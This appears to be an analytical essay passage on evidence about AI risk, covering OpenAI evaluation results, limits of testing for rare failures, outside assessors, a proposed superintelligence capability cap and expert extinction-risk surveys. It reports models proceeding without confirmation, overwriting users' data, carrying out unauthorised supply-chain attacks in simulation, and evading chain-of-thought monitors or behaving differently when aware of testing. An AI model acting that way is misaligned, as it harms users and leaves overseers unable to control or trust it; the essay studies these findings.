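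One test in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 checks whether a model asks for confirmation when it should while operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations. If it misses 7% of the confirmations it should request, and each miss is independent, it has a 52% chance of proceeding without permission at least once in a job that requires ten. Another test checks whether the model overwrites a user's changes and data placed in its working environment. Sol avoided this 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model finished the task correctly without overwriting the user's work only 44% of the time. OpenAI designed this test to be hard, so the failure rate in everyday use is presumably much lower.

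Even a large simulation can't rule out rare failures. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had received no serious flags in 54,000 tasks. That would show, with 95% confidence, only that its serious failure rate was below about 3 in 54,000, or 1 in 18,000. At that rate, it could still fail seriously 55 times in a million tasks. The developers would need three billion tasks without a serious failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

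Simulations are also least accurate for rare behaviour. To simulate chat conversations, OpenAI replays old exchanges, has the new model write the final reply and uses software to label the results. The company tested this method on GPT-5.5 by comparing the simulation's predictions with the model's behaviour in real use. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly for less common problems. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to release a chatbot, but the risks that matter in choosing a target for advanced AI all involve rare behaviour.

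Different tests of the same model can also give opposite results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better at staying in scope than its predecessor, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that others rely on. Mint notes that these attacks took place only in simulation. Both findings can be true if the model oversteps less often in ordinary work but more often when it has the opportunity and skill to carry out an attack. For someone worried about catastrophe, the institute's finding deserves more weight.

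Models may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's results, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. thezvi argues that developers are losing ground when a new model only matches the old one's alignment scores, because tests become more misleading as models become more capable. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but mostly when researchers had instructed it to try, so the finding is weak evidence of how often the model would do so unprompted.

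Most of these figures come from the company that sells the models. Its unfavourable results are fairly credible, since it had no commercial reason to invent a fault that prevented a product launch, but its favourable ones need outside confirmation. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

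Altman had promised such assessors "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the assessors got much less. Only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. For now, outsiders are likely to learn about a problem only if it falls within the scope they agreed on.

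### What developers aim for

Neither target describes what developers are building. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on training the model's values and another on whether it obeys restrictions, such as warnings and automatic reviews of its actions. OpenAI trains its models to follow both a company-wide policy on high-risk actions and any confirmation rules that a product's developer has set. With earlier models, OpenAI relied partly on cautious prompts to prevent irreversible damage, such as overwriting people's data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid such damage so that it could work more independently.

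Combining values and restrictions is reasonable, because values can guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation, and restrictions can stop it when its values are wrong. But the combination makes failures hard to use as evidence about a design that uses only one of them. When an agent oversteps its authority, it may have failed to learn the restriction, or it may have learned to care so much about finishing the job that it overrode the restriction.

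Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have also proposed a different kind of limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes their plan to cap how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became far more capable than humans can understand. The cap would rise as safety techniques became more trusted and people's own abilities developed, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

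This is close to a staged plan, with the modest stage defined by ability instead of by task. It has the usual weakness of such plans, which is that it leaves open who would enforce the cap and what governments would do. The proposed measure is also doubtful. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI does suggest that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models, an area where its own recent results have been getting worse.

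### What experts expect

Surveys of experts might provide the probabilities if present systems can't. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that can do everything people can. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 the median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

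In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers evidently think a wide range of futures is possible, which fits the ambitious option in the running example better than the modest one.

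Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes this picture and reports the complaint that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. The choice of respondents is a more direct problem for the estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who attend meetings about existential risk are likely to think it is high. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 researchers and found little concern about existential risk.

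Even if the experts agreed, their answers wouldn't separate the outcomes that matter for comparing the targets. The AI Impacts scale puts extinction and everything worse in one category, and the February survey combines extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive in comfort or in misery. If two respondents both answer 10%, one could mean a 10% chance of painless extinction and the other a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of vast suffering. A difference of that size was enough to reverse a cautious person's choice between the two options.

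The upper end of the scale has a similar fault. Most respondents would probably rate a peaceful and prosperous settlement as extremely good even if it fell far short of a near-best future, so their optimism doesn't show which of the two they expect. The questions also cover what will happen, without specifying what developers aim for. To learn how much risk a modest target would remove, researchers would have to ask the same people for their probabilities under each target.
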